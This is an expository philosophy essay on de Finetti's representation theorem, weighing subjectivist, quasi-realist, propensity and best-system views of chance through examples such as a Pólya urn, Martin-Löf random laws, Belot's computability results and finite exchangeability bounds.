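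Suppose a hypnotist may convince Enzo tonight that the coin always lands heads. If the hypnosis works, Enzo will bet everything on heads tomorrow. But he can ask himself *now* what he expects from tomorrow's tosses if the hypnosis works and if it fails. Unless he thinks minds can influence coins, his answers will be the same, and so will his weights over θ. His Cr* therefore gives practically no credence to the claim that the hypnosis would change the chances.

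Schwarz says the same about "if our beliefs about chance were different, the chances would be different". When we imagine people having different beliefs about a coin, we hold its weight and shape fixed. He proposes that we hold its chance of heads fixed too, which makes the sentence false. Enzo can also sensibly say that his credence in heads was 0.3 but the chance was 0.7, or that nobody will ever know the true half-life of radium-227.

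A critic may answer that if Enzo had started with different credences, he would have had a different Cr* and made different claims about chance. That is correct, but believers in chance also make different claims when they have different beliefs, and it doesn't follow that the chances themselves would be different. The critic would do better to ask what would make one of these claims true.

### True, or only treated as true?

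Lewis suspected that quasi-realists are only pretending. In "Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism", his chapter in Kalderon's *Fictionalism in Metaphysics* (2005), he supposed that Blackburn's programme for ethics had succeeded completely, so that Blackburn could repeat everything a moral realist says. Lewis then looked for something Blackburn says that the realist won't repeat, and found it in the projectivism with which Blackburn introduces his view. Lewis thought this works like prefacing one's remarks with "let's make believe that moral realism is true, though it isn't", which withdraws the speaker's commitment to whatever follows.

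Blackburn rejected the comparison, and *Lewis and Blackburn on quasi-realism and fictionalism* (2006) offers a more general argument against it. Schwarz, in his blog post *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* (2025), summarises the objection as follows. Lewis ignores a third possibility, which is that someone who says that eating people is wrong may be expressing an attitude rather than describing a moral fact or pretending to. Schwarz nevertheless thinks that Lewis had a good point about more theoretical claims, such as that there are moral properties which we detect and which then cause our attitudes. That is an ordinary claim about the world, and quasi-realists think it is false, so they are pretending if they repeat it.

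For chance, the matching theoretical claim would be that chances are basic quantities which we somehow detect by watching outcomes. Schwarz does not want to repeat this claim, so he need not pretend it is true. But late in the draft he calls the reality of chances "an illusion", which no realist would say. By Lewis's test, he thereby takes back at least some of what he said earlier, that some claims about half-lives are true and others false.

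A harder problem is that claims about chance are true or false only relative to a pair, and the world seems to fix only one member of it. Suppose somebody tosses the coin ten times, gets ten heads, and melts it. Enzo's credence that θ was above 0.7 is now about 98%. A believer in chance thinks that the coin had a definite value of θ, which may have been 0.7 or lower. Schwarz avoids the bug because he can allow for all these values, but on his view nothing that happened determines which of them was the coin's.

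Schwarz does justify using the word "true" for claims about chance. Enzo can say it is true that the coin was biased, reason from this claim, disagree with people who deny it, and admit that he may be wrong. But if a true claim about chance also needs something in the world to make it true, Schwarz's account gives only an imitation of truth.

### What a correct prior costs

Schwarz offers an optional last step to readers who still find this too subjective, perhaps because two scientists with different credences could defend very different half-lives for radium. He supposes that objective criteria select one initial credence function, or perhaps a few, as correct. We can then extend the correct function to cover chances, as we did with Enzo's, and a rational person's credences should match the result.

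People's actual credences about chance can then fail to match their credences about outcomes. The woman in the earlier example is certain that the chance of heads is 50% but has credence 0.9 in heads, with no inadmissible evidence. On Skyrms's account, that description of her had to be wrong, but now it can be right, in which case she is irrational. Bayes' rule and the Principal Principle, which Enzo obeyed automatically, become norms that a person can break. Schwarz thinks these norms are less mysterious than they are for someone who believes in basic chances, because they follow from the single norm of having the correct credences and don't require information about one part of reality to guide our opinions about a completely separate part.

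A subjectivist of de Finetti's kind would find the idea of a correct prior hard to accept, because it implies that the numerologist is in error, which de Finetti refused to say. Many people will welcome that implication, but somebody has to say what makes a prior correct, and Schwarz mentions objective criteria without settling on any. No series of tosses would show whether Enzo's uniform weights or Carla's are the correct ones to start with, so de Finetti's reason for calling unknown chances meaningless seems to count equally against correct priors.

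The step also requires the correct prior to have the right symmetries. Schwarz himself doubts this in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025) and suspects that our own symmetries come from limited computing power rather than ideal rationality. Anyone who stops before the last step avoids these problems. Enzo can still call the numerologist's claims about chance false, but the numerologist, if he is coherent, can say the same about Enzo's.

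## Realists: what the theorem leaves out

When Enzo and the numerologist disagree about a coin's chance of heads, a realist about chance thinks that at most one of them is right, and that which one, if either, depends on the coin and how people toss it. Realists can accept everything de Finetti proved. Lewis called himself a subjectivist and, like de Finetti, described belief using credences, but he thought that science also needs chances and that neither can replace the other. He admitted that philosophers may find chance troublesome, but added, "If we can't understand it, so much the worse for us." He thought even ordinary coin tosses were chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. Readers who doubted this could consider radioactive decay instead.

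### Which belief explains which

De Finetti starts from the symmetry in Enzo's credences and derives something like an unknown chance. Lewis doesn't discuss exchangeability in his 1980 paper, but his treatment of coin tossing suggests the opposite order, in which people have symmetric credences about outcomes because of their beliefs about chances.

Suppose someone thinks that the chance of heads on each toss is h, and would still be h however the earlier tosses had turned out. Lewis regards this as a kind of causal independence, and compares it to his beard, which he would have had whatever his politics. Using the Principal Principle, he shows that this causal independence implies probabilistic independence, so the chance of HHT is h × h × (1 − h). HTH and THH have the same chance, so she should give all three sequences the same credence, given h. This holds for every value of h that she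 takes seriously, so her overall credences are exchangeable.

This order also makes sense of cases where the symmetry breaks down. If somebody sticks chewing gum to the coin after 500 tosses, Enzo may stop treating toss 501 as interchangeable with toss 1. A realist says Enzo does so because he thinks the gum may have changed the chance of heads. A subjectivist can answer that Enzo needs only an opinion about whether gum affects how coins land. Donald Gillies develops the realist's thought into an objection to de Finetti. He argues that we can safely assume exchangeability only where we already believe the trials are objectively independent.

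### A Pólya urn

A realist can also point to cases where the theorem produces a fixed unknown chance although no such chance exists. A Pólya urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The probability of white on the first draw is 1/2. If the first ball is white, the urn then holds two white balls and one black, so the probability of two whites is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. After two whites, the urn holds three white balls and one black, so the probability of WWB is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. WBW and BWW each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In any series of n draws, the denominators run from 2 to n + 1. If w of the draws are white and b are black, the numerators for the white draws run from 1 to w and those for the black draws from 1 to b, whatever the order.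 The sequence therefore has probability w! b!/(n + 1)!.

This is Enzo's formula for the bent coin. If he knows how the urn works, his credences about the draws are exchangeable and his μ is uniform. By the representation theorem, he reasons as if the urn had a fixed but unknown chance of yielding white. But the chance of white changes at every draw, and Enzo always knows it because he can keep count of the balls. The table compares the urn with a coin whose chance of heads, unknown to Enzo, is 0.7.

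| Results so far | Balls in the urn | Chance of white next | Chance of heads next | Enzo's credence in white or heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 white, 1 black | 1/2 | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| W or H | 2 white, 1 black | 2/3 | 0.7 | 2/3 |
| WW or HH | 3 white, 1 black | 3/4 | 0.7 | 3/4 |
| WWB or HHT | 3 white, 2 black | 3/5 | 0.7 | 3/5 |

A run of heads is evidence of a bias that the coin had all along, whereas drawing a run of white balls from the urn makes further white balls more likely. Enzo has 40% credence that the frequency of white will settle above 0.6, but the urn has no hidden propensity above 0.6 before the first draw.

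If Enzo supposes that the limiting frequency will be 0.7, his credence in white on the first draw rises from 1/2 to 0.7, just as his credence in heads does. A realist can say that the limit is evidence about the coin's chance of heads. But Enzo already knows that the chance of white from the urn is 1/2, so in Lewis's terms the limit is inadmissible evidence, like a witness's report of the outcome. Skyrms's stable conditional credence therefore matches the realist's chance for the coin but not for the urn.

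Suppose a sealed box prints a W or a B every second. It contains either a Pólya urn or a bent coin with a letter on each side, and Enzo has credence 50% in each. His credence will stay at 50% however many letters he reads, because he assigns each sequence the same probability under both hypotheses. But suppose the box also has a button that returns the urn to one white ball and one black, and does nothing to the coin. After ten Ws in a row, Enzo presses it. The probability of another W is now 1/2 if the box contains the urn, but still 11/12 if it contains the coin. If the next letter is W, his credence that the box contains the coin rises to about 65%, and if it is B, his credence falls to about 14%. With enough presses, he can become almost certain which one the box contains.

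A subjectivist can reply that Enzo's credences about the urn and the coin differ when we consider a larger set of events. Suppose someone presses the button between one series and the next. Enzo's credence that both series begin with W is 1/4 for the urn and 1/3 for the coin. He treats all the coin's results as interchangeable, but he treats the urn's results as interchangeable only within a series, and different series as independent. The representation of his credences about many series therefore has a separate unknown θ for each series of draws from the urn, but only one θ for the coin.

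This reply seems right. It also covers a button that nobody presses, because Enzo has credences conditional on someone pressing it, and he can base them on the fact that the urn would then hold one ball of each colour. The example still refutes the simple view that μ, for a single series, is always a credence about a propensity. To show that we need chances as well as balls and buttons, a realist would have to describe two set-ups that have different chances but are otherwise identical, even in everything that ever happens to them. Realists themselves disagree about whether that is possible.

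### Propensities and best systems

Propensity theorists can say that two worlds could contain exactly the same events but different chances. For example, each world might contain a coin that somebody tosses ten times and then melts, with a chance of heads of 0.7 in one world and 0.6 in the other. Khawaja (2022), in *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, groups several views of this kind. On some, a chance is a basic disposition, and on others it is part of a fundamental law that leaves outcomes open. Their defenders all take chance to be something beyond the pattern of events, and use it to explain that pattern.

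On the best-system account, chances are the probabilities in the best summary of a world's history, so worlds with the same events must have the same chances. Lewis wanted to believe something like this in 1980 but thought his own principle ruled it out, because of the problem he later called the "big, bad bug". He adopted the account in 1994, together with the revised principle.

Belot describes two ways these chances can differ from the frequencies. If 50.13% of a finite series of tosses land heads, a theory that gives heads a chance of 50% may be the better summary because it is simpler. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the best theory may give heads a chance of 1 on odd-numbered tosses and 0 on even-numbered ones, although heads comes up half the time.

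The best-system account also accommodates probabilities outside fundamental physics more easily than a propensity theory does. Schwarz points out that epidemiologists and ecologists use probabilities, and that their work doesn't seem to need chances in fundamental physics. A good summary of the world might include probabilities of infection, whereas a propensity theorist has to find something in the world for those probabilities to measure.

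For a propensity theorist, de Finetti's theorem leaves out the chance itself, since even an endless series of tosses could have a limiting frequency that differs from the coin's propensity. A best-system theorist can agree with Enzo that his uncertainty is about how the tosses will turn out, but may complain that he considers too few patterns. Enzo has credence zero that the tosses will alternate forever, but on the best-system account that is a possible history with chances of its own.

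### Why should a chance guide belief?

Subjectivists ask propensity theorists in return why knowing a coin's propensity should tell us how to bet, if the propensity is separate from how the coin lands. Lewis saw no great puzzle about why credences guide action, since a high credence in rain is largely a disposition to act as if it will rain. But chances guide action only through credences, so the Principal Principle needs a justification.

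In a 1994 passage that Khawaja quotes, Lewis told his opponents to posit whatever they liked, but not to call it chance until they had shown that knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. He thought he could see, "dimly but well enough", how knowledge of frequencies and best systems could do this. Ned Hall argued in 2004 that propensity theorists apparently have to add the Principal Principle as a separate basic rule of rationality.

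Khawaja tries to derive the principle from a more general rule, that we should form beliefs by methods with the highest chance of giving us mostly true ones. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7, and you treat the tosses as independent, each with a probability of 0.7. You will then be nearly certain that about 70% of a long series of tosses will land heads, so you will believe it. By the law of large numbers, this belief has a chance close to 1 of being true. If you had used 0.5 instead, you would have believed that about half the tosses would land heads, and that belief would have had almost no chance of being true.

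A sceptic will ask why we should care about having a high *chance* of being right, which looks like the original question again. Khawaja acknowledges that the argument may appear circular, but thinks best-system theorists are in a similar position. Nobody can observe the whole history of the world, so they too must rely on evidence that has a good chance of being a reliable guide to it. This is a fair reply to Lewis, but it is less effective against de Finetti, because Enzo's version of the Principal Principle follows from his own credences and requires no rule connecting them to a further quantity.

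### Laws that require random sequences

Barrett and Chen try to avoid the circle by changing the content of the laws. An ordinary law L about an endless series of tosses might be that the tosses are independent and each has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. L gives chance 1 to a limiting frequency of 1/2, but it is compatible with every toss landing heads. Barrett and Chen replace L with L*, which requires the sequence of outcomes to be Martin-Löf random with respect to fair tosses.

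The mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined this kind of randomness in 1966. Roughly, a sequence is random if it passes every test that a computer program could apply for patterns that would be astonishing in fair tosses, such as endless alternation. The frequency of heads in a random sequence always approaches 1/2. But a random sequence can begin with any finite series of results, even a million heads, because randomness depends on the whole endless sequence. For a biased coin with, say, a 0.9 chance of heads, the law would require randomness with respect to tosses with that chance.

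Suppose Livia is certain of L*, and her credences given L* are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, those credences are a mixture of i.i.d. distributions, and μ gives her credences about the limiting frequency. L* logically implies that this frequency is 1/2, so if she is coherent she must give that limit credence 1, which puts all the weight of μ at 1/2. Her credence in any particular sequence of n tosses is therefore (1/2)^n, the same as its probability according to the law.

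She also treats the tosses as independent, so learning how some of them landed doesn't change her credence about the others. Barrett and Chen count evidence as admissible if, under the law, it has positive probability and is independent of the outcome in question. With that definition, they recover Lewis's claim that admissible evidence doesn't change your credence in the outcome once you know its chance.

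If Livia believed L instead, the proof would fail. L gives chance 1 to a limiting frequency of 1/2, but she would need the Principal Principle to get from chance 1 to credence 1. With L* she only needs to be certain of what her beliefs imply.

Her credences have to be exchangeable only *given* the law. Before she knows which law holds, she may consider laws on which each outcome depends on the one before, as in Marta's weather. Her overall credences will then usually not be exchangeable. If she learns that a law of this kind is true, a similar argument leads her to that law's transition chances. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) applies the original argument to credences about quantum measurements.

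Barrett and Chen also prove an approximate version for a world with only W tosses. Their finite law requires that the frequency of heads be within √(log W / W) of 1/2 and that no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. A person who learns such a law no longer has exactly exchangeable credences, because the law excludes HTHTHT… but allows most rearrangements of it. Barrett and Chen therefore average her credences over all rearrangements and add up the errors from the averaging, the finite length of the sequence and the remaining uncertainty about the frequency.

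If W is 2^100, or about 10^30, their bound puts her credence in heads on any one toss within 10^-14 of 1/2. The bound is less informative about long sequences. For a particular sequence of 1,024 tosses, it allows an error of about 10^-11, but that sequence has a probability of only 2^-1024 if the tosses are fair. For a sequence of any fixed length, the error shrinks to zero as W grows.

The proof assumes that Livia's credences given the law are exchangeable. Barrett and Chen defend this as a precise form of the inductive assumption that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's, and they accept Hume's point that nobody can justify induction without circular reasoning. Someone whose credences given the law are not exchangeable can believe L* and still coherently reject the Principal Principle, although Lewis meant the principle to apply to every reasonable person.

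The change in the law may be harder for a realist to accept. Lewis thought that every frequency had some chance, but under L* every limiting frequency except 1/2 is impossible. This removes the big, bad bug, but the proof also depends on it. Livia could take the same steps under a law that required only a limiting frequency of 1/2. Requiring randomness mainly makes L* a more believable substitute for an ordinary law of chance, since it also excludes endless alternation.

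Barrett and Chen deny that this is simple frequentism, because the law contains a probability distribution that nobody obtained by counting outcomes. They add that realists can accept L* whether they think laws govern events or only summarise them. Still, L* can guide Livia's expectations because it is directly about how the tosses turn out. The subjectivist asked about a propensity that could be the same whatever the outcomes were, and the proof does not show why anyone should be guided by that.

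### Chances that no program can follow

Even if chances are summaries of what happens, people may be unable to follow them. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, asks which chances could guide someone whose initial credences are computable, meaning that a program could calculate them to any precision. Enzo's credences are computable because a program can calculate h! t!/(n + 1)! for any sequence.

Belot treats each endless sequence of heads and tails as a possible world. A reductionist theory of chance then assigns probability distributions to worlds on the basis of their outcomes, though it may leave some worlds without any chances. He considers five simple theories:

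- On super-determinism, each world has a law that makes its own history certain.
- On computable super-determinism, only sequences that a program could print have such laws, and all other worlds have no chances.
- On basic frequentism, a world where the frequency of heads approaches r has i.i.d. tosses with chance r of heads.
- Computable frequentism is the same, except that r must be a number that a program could calculate.
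- A toy best-system theory gives deterministic laws to the computable sequences, and gives i.i.d. laws to the remaining sequences with computable frequencies.

To defer to one of these theories, you must match your credences to each law's chances when you suppose that the law holds. Belot calculates conditional credences by dividing one credence by another, so you must also give every law a credence above zero. You can do that for at most countably many laws. Super-determinism and basic frequentism have uncountably many, so nobody can defer to them in this sense.

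You can defer to the other three theories, but not with computable credences. For deterministic laws, the argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. If you give some credence to the law that makes a certain sequence inevitable, and then watch that sequence unfold, you will eventually predict each new outcome with high confidence. So if you defer to all the computable deterministic laws, you will learn to predict every computable sequence. But if a program can calculate your credences, another program can use it to print, roughly speaking, whichever outcome you think less likely at each step. That sequence is computable, but you will never learn to predict it.

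Computable frequentism leads to a similar problem. Belot shows that if someone with computable credences deferred to every computable chance of heads, we could use those credences to build a program that learns to predict the binary digits of every computable number. Putnam's argument rules out such a program as well.

Belot then tries a weaker requirement, that your credence in heads on the next toss should converge to the chance as you see more tosses, whichever law is true. Enzo's credences meet this requirement for both kinds of frequentism. No computable credences meet it for the toy best-system theory, because of its deterministic laws.

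| Theory of chance | Can anyone defer to it? | Can anyone with computable credences? | Can computable credences converge to its chances for the next toss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-determinism | No | No | No |
| Computable super-determinism | Yes | No | No |
| Basic frequentism | No | No | Yes |
| Computable frequentism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toy best-system theory | Yes | No | No |

A best-system theorist could avoid the result by recognising fewer laws. If one program can calculate all the laws, then under mild further conditions a person with computable credences can defer to them. But any such set of laws leaves out infinitely many computable sequences, and it is hard to see a principled reason for leaving out those particular ones. The theorist could also say that rationality requires more than any computer can do. Belot finds that unsatisfactory, much like requiring us to work out,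 for every program, whether it will ever stop running, which no program can do. He sets propensities aside because his framework doesn't cover them, without claiming that they escape the problem.

### Between de Finetti and the best system

Krzysztof Mierzewski and Francesca Zaffora Blando respond to Belot by letting chances depend partly on the believer. Barrett and Chen describe their project as making best-system chance relative to a person's credences. According to the Jowett Society abstract, which describes joint work with Mierzewski, the symmetries in a person's credences can be seen as implicitly providing a best-system theory of chance.

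If the frequency of heads in a history approaches 0.7, for example, Enzo's symmetry matches that history to i.i.d. tosses with a 0.7 chance of heads. His implicit theory of chance is therefore basic frequentism. Marta's symmetry matches a history to a Markov chain that has the same transition frequencies. By the ergodic decomposition, both defer to these chances automatically, whether or not their credences are computable.

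According to Belot's table, nobody can defer to basic frequentism. Yet Enzo now does so automatically, because de Finetti's decomposition assigns his credences conditional on all the limiting frequencies at once, as Skyrms does, rather than calculating each one by dividing probabilities.

Belot considers this way of defining deference in an appendix and rejects it as too easy to satisfy. Under this definition, Enzo and Irene both defer to basic frequentism, even though Irene never learns from the tosses, and everyone defers to super-determinism. Belot thinks deferring to chance should include being open to learning what the chances are. This seems a good reason not to treat automatic deference as a sign of rationality, though de Finetti never offered it as one.

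The abstract describes a spectrum of views between de Finetti's and the traditional best-system account, which differ in how much the chances depend on a person's inductive assumptions. On the traditional account, standards such as simplicity and informativeness settle the chances, regardless of the symmetries in anyone's beliefs. For de Finetti, those symmetries determine what the possible chances are. Someone with an intermediate view might count only the symmetries that scientists share.

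A best-system theorist who moves towards de Finetti gives up some objectivity. If a coin alternates between heads and tails forever, Enzo's symmetry gives heads a chance of 1/2 on every toss. If Marta thinks about coins as she does about the weather, her symmetry gives heads a chance of 0 after each head and 1 after each tail. They could agree about every event in the world's history and still disagree about the chances, which Lewis had hoped to rule out.

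## Whether the derivation needs an infinite sequence

Enzo and Marta's disagreement about the alternating coin assumed that somebody tosses it forever, which nobody will. De Finetti's theorem also needs more tosses than anyone will make, because it requires Enzo's credences to be exchangeable for every number of tosses. If they are exchangeable only for a fixed number of tosses, they need not be a mixture of i.i.d. distributions.

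### Two balls

Rosa is about to draw both balls from an urn that holds one white ball and one black ball. She is certain that the colours will differ and equally confident of either order, so her credences are exchangeable.

As with the red and black balls earlier, no mixture of i.i.d. draws fits these credences. Any mixture that gives two whites probability zero must give two blacks probability one. Diaconis (1977) used the same example in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*.

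Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, trace the failure to negative correlation. Someone who is unsure of θ treats a white ball as evidence for higher values of θ, so seeing one can never make them less confident that the next will be white. But Rosa's credence in white falls from 1/2 to 0 when she sees a white ball. Anyone who draws without replacement from an urn of known composition also becomes less confident of white after seeing a white ball, though the drop is usually smaller.

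The finite half of the urn proof still applies to Rosa, but she can't take the further step from urns to a fixed θ.

### Extending the series

Exchangeable credences about some trials are extendable to n trials if they could be part of exchangeable credences about n trials. Rosa's credences are not extendable even to three. Exchangeability would require every pair of the three draws to differ in colour, but with only two colours, at least two draws must match.

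Now suppose the urn holds 100 balls, half of them white, and Rosa will draw two without replacement. Her credence that both will be white is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if she put the first ball back before drawing again. These credences are extendable to 100 draws but no further. Kerns and Székely show why by considering the variance of the total number of whites. Each pair of draws has a correlation of −1/99, and if every pair in a series of more than 100 draws had that correlation, the variance would be negative, which is impossible.

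Being extendable forever is a much stronger condition. It is equivalent to being a mixture of i.i.d. distributions: de Finetti's theorem shows that such a mixture is necessary, and it is sufficient because the same mixture can be applied to further trials. *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability* (Wood 1992) calculates the probability that a randomly chosen exchangeable credence meets this condition. If every way of dividing your confidence among the possible numbers of heads is equally likely, the probability is two thirds for two tosses, 30% for three, just under 2% for five, and about two in a hundred million for ten.

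Wood's result shows that exchangeability over a fixed number of trials is a far weaker assumption than the one de Finetti used. It doesn't show that people's opinions about coins are rarely extendable, because nobody chooses credences at random. Most random choices would be strange, such as high credence in four or six heads but almost none in five. Enzo gives every number of heads the same credence, and his credences are extendable forever, however many tosses he starts with.

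### How close is close enough?

Rosa's credence of 0.2475 is nearly what it would be if she treated the draws as i.i.d. Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that this happens whenever the trials of interest are a small part of a long exchangeable series. They measured the distance between two probability distributions as twice the largest difference in the probabilities that the two give to any event, so distances run from 0 to 2. Suppose someone's credences about k trials are extendable to n trials, and each trial has c possible outcomes. The distance from her credences about the k trials to the nearest mixture of i.i.d. distributions is then at most

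2ck/n.

It is also at most

k(k − 1)/n,

however many outcomes there are. For coin tosses, c is 2 and the first bound is 4k/n. This is the better of the two for more than five tosses, and the other is better for fewer than five.

For Rosa's two draws from 100 balls, k(k − 1)/n is 0.02, so a suitable mixture differs from her credences by at most 0.01 for any event. The difference is largest for the event that the two balls match. Her credence in a match is about 0.495, whereas every mixture gives a match a probability of at least 1/2. The table shows the same calculation for urns of other sizes, again with half the balls white.

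| Balls in the urn | Credence in two whites | Largest difference for any event | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2222 | 0.0556 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 0.0051 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.2497 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews the argument behind the bounds. As in the urn proof, the first k trials are like draws without replacement from an urn of n balls. To get the mixture, we keep the same credences about the urn's composition but put each ball back after drawing it, which makes little difference when the urn is large and the draws are few. In this approximation, θ is the frequency in the n trials, and the weights are the person's credences about that frequency.

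The difference between drawing with and without replacement can depend heavily on the number of possible outcomes. If you draw 23 balls from 365 with different numbers, no number can repeat without replacement, but with replacement the probability of a repeat is about 51%, as in the birthday problem. If the balls are instead unnumbered and come in only two colours, the two methods are much harder to tell apart.

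The bounds apply to credences about whole events, so predictions may still be far apart after a very surprising run of draws. Suppose Rosa keeps drawing from the urn of 100 balls and the first 50 are all white. She is then certain that the next is black, while someone who treats the draws as i.i.d. with θ = 1/2 still has credence 1/2 in white. This doesn't violate the bounds, because both thought such a run almost impossible beforehand. If the distance is small, Rosa can still expect her predictions to be close to those of the mixture on average.

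### Negative weights

Kerns and Székely also prove that any exchangeable distribution over a fixed number of trials is exactly a mixture of i.i.d. distributions if some of the weights can be negative. For Rosa's first urn, they give a weight of −1/2 to θ = 0, 2 to θ = 1/2, and −1/2 to θ = 1. The weights add up to 1, and they give the right probability for two whites:

(−1/2 × 0) + (2 × 1/4) + (−1/2 × 1) = 0.

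Even Bayes' rule gives the correct result. After a white ball, multiplying each weight by θ and rescaling gives weights of 0, 2 and −1, so the probability of a second white is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.

But these weights can't be anybody's credences about a chance. If your credence that θ = 1 were −1/2, you would pay someone 50 cents to take a ticket that pays them a dollar if θ = 1 and nothing otherwise. If your credence that θ = 1/2 were 2, you would pay two dollars for a ticket that pays at most one. Either way you would be certain to lose money, so the weights are incoherent by de Finetti's own standard.

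Kerns and Székely also use negative weights for other purposes, such as deriving the statistics of quantum particles that cannot share a state from those of independent particles. Negative weights don't seem to help with the philosophical question, because they don't behave like uncertainty about an unknown chance. In de Finetti's mixtures μ behaves exactly like such uncertainty, which is why the mixtures were interesting.

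### The gap at a fixed length

Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, asks whether data could count against the hypothesis that trials are i.i.d. without counting against the hypothesis that they are exchangeable. For infinite sequences with outcomes of any ordinary kind, they could not, because de Finetti's theorem implies that an event with a probability of at most 1% under every i.i.d. distribution also has a probability of at most 1% under every exchangeable one.

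If we fix the number of trials at N, exchangeable credences can give very different probabilities from an i.i.d. distribution. If you draw N numbered balls from an urn without replacement until it is empty, you are certain to get N different numbers, and your credences about the order are exchangeable. Under an i.i.d. distribution, the probability of getting each number exactly once is at most N!/N^N. That is about 0.6% for seven balls, 0.04% for ten, and less than one in three million for 18.

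The gap is much smaller for coins and grows only in proportion to the square root of N. Someone with exchangeable credences can be certain that exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses will land heads, but no i.i.d. distribution gives this a probability above about 2.52%. A statistician who had decided in advance to reject the i.i.d. hypothesis if exactly 500 tosses landed heads could therefore do so at the usual 5% level.

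Vovk's result is compatible with Diaconis and Freedman's bounds, because the bounds compare a short stretch of a series with a mixture, while Vovk compares the whole series. Someone who is certain that 1,000 tosses will include exactly 500 heads can treat the first ten as i.i.d., and her probability for any event involving those ten will be off by at most 0.02. But she can't base her later predictions on anything like a fixed chance. If 480 of the first 900 tosses land heads, her credence in heads on the next is 20/100, and before the last toss she is certain how it will land.

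Vovk thinks the gap has a limited effect on conformal prediction, which assumes only exchangeability and gives ranges for future observations with a guaranteed error rate. Also assuming that the data are i.i.d. would usually lead to similar ranges, except for data that would be untypical of i.i.d. trials.

### Tosses that nobody makes

Critics say that a chance derived from an infinite sequence of tosses depends on beliefs about trials that will never take place. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov insisted that we never observe infinite sequences. Vovk reports that Kolmogorov even objected when a journal he edited planned to publish a paper about infinite random sequences by one of his students and two close collaborators. The blog post *Nine Counter-Arguments To Frequentism* recounts a related argument that Hájek makes against frequentists. To get a limiting frequency for radium,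 we have to imagine infinitely many radium atoms, and so a world "utterly bizarre" compared with ours.

The objection is weaker against de Finetti than against a frequentist. A frequentist needs a fact about how endless tosses would turn out, and Schwarz doubts that there is one. Enzo needs only opinions about finite numbers of tosses. Diaconis and Skyrms, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Struggling with de Finetti’s Representation Theorem*, call an infinite sequence exchangeable if all its finite initial segments are. Schwarz's proof also avoids infinite sequences, and assumes instead that Enzo's credences set no upper limit on the number of tosses. Vovk agrees that de Finetti's theorem applies when we leave the number of trials open.

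This covers a scientist who hasn't decided when to stop, but not someone who knows that the coin will be melted down after ten tosses. Offering her a bet on the eleventh toss that we call off if the toss never happens doesn't help, because she is certain that we will call it off and can name any betting rate without risking a loss. Coherence therefore doesn't constrain her opinions about further tosses, and de Finetti can hardly rely on those opinions, since he wanted somebody to be able to settle every bet.

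Her credences about the ten tosses may still be a mixture. If she gives every number of heads the same credence, as Enzo does, uniform weights over θ will fit. But so will other weights, because her credences about ten tosses determine only the first ten moments of μ, just as credences about three tosses couldn't distinguish Enzo from Nina. So she may have no definite credence that the coin's chance of heads is above 0.6, although a believer in chance would expect her to have one.

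Zabell prefers to do without θ. He thinks the infinite element in the usual derivation of Laplace's rule is unnecessary and can mislead, and that the fraction of successes in a finite series can replace the unknown chance. This works for a biologist who tags every raven she sees, because there are only so many ravens and the unknown quantity is the proportion that are black. It works less well for the doomed coin. If seven of its ten tosses land heads, Zabell's unknown quantity is 7/10, but that result is compatible with many different chances of heads.

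Subjectivists who want something closer to chance can use the approximation. It is within δ for every event about k tosses if the person's credences are extendable to 2k/δ tosses. For 100 tosses and an error of 0.02, 10,000 tosses are enough. The approximate chance is then the frequency in those 10,000 tosses, which would differ slightly from the frequency in a million. Enzo expects a typical difference of about 0.004. A realist will still object that a coin's chance of heads shouldn't depend at all on how many more times people toss it.

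Barrett and Chen point out that although nobody can toss a coin forever, many cosmological theories represent the underlying sequence of elementary events in the universe as unbounded. That may help with laws about particles of one kind, but any particular coin can still be tossed only finitely many times.

Critics therefore need cases where people reasonably speak of an unknown chance, but where no one has definite opinions about a series long enough to approximate it. Pointing out that every series ends is not enough. The coin that somebody melts after ten tosses looks like such a case. Subjectivists have to show that the person regards a much longer series as exchangeable, and this gets harder as the series grows. An error of at most 0.001 over 1,000 tosses requires a series of two million, which would take nearly four months at one toss every five seconds. Someone who thinks that the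 coin would wear down in that time, and that wear might affect how it lands, does not think the order of the tosses is irrelevant. She could instead imagine two million tosses of a coin that stays as it is now, but a realist will say that she is then imagining its chance of heads staying the same.

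## Whether one must be certain that the frequency settles

If we grant the subjectivist an endless series, Enzo's exchangeable credences commit him to being certain that the frequency of heads settles, though he may never have considered the question. But a machine could produce one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of heads would then swing between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever, and Enzo's predictions would swing with it.

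| Tosses so far | Frequency of heads | Enzo's credence in heads next | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 0.677 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 64 heads |
| 127 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 128 tails |

Enzo gives this sequence credence zero, which means little by itself, since he gives credence zero to every particular endless sequence. But he also gives credence zero to the whole set of sequences whose frequency never settles, because the strong law of large numbers gives that set probability zero for every θ. Because that credence is zero, no number of tosses can raise it, whatever the results.

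Someone who gave the doubling pattern a credence of one in a million, and otherwise agreed with Enzo, would be more than 99.9% sure of the pattern after 31 tosses that fit it. She would then expect the next 32 tosses to land tails, while Enzo would still have credence 2/3 in heads on the next toss. Schwarz thinks a rational person should give some credence to deterministic patterns, and so shouldn't have exchangeable credences.

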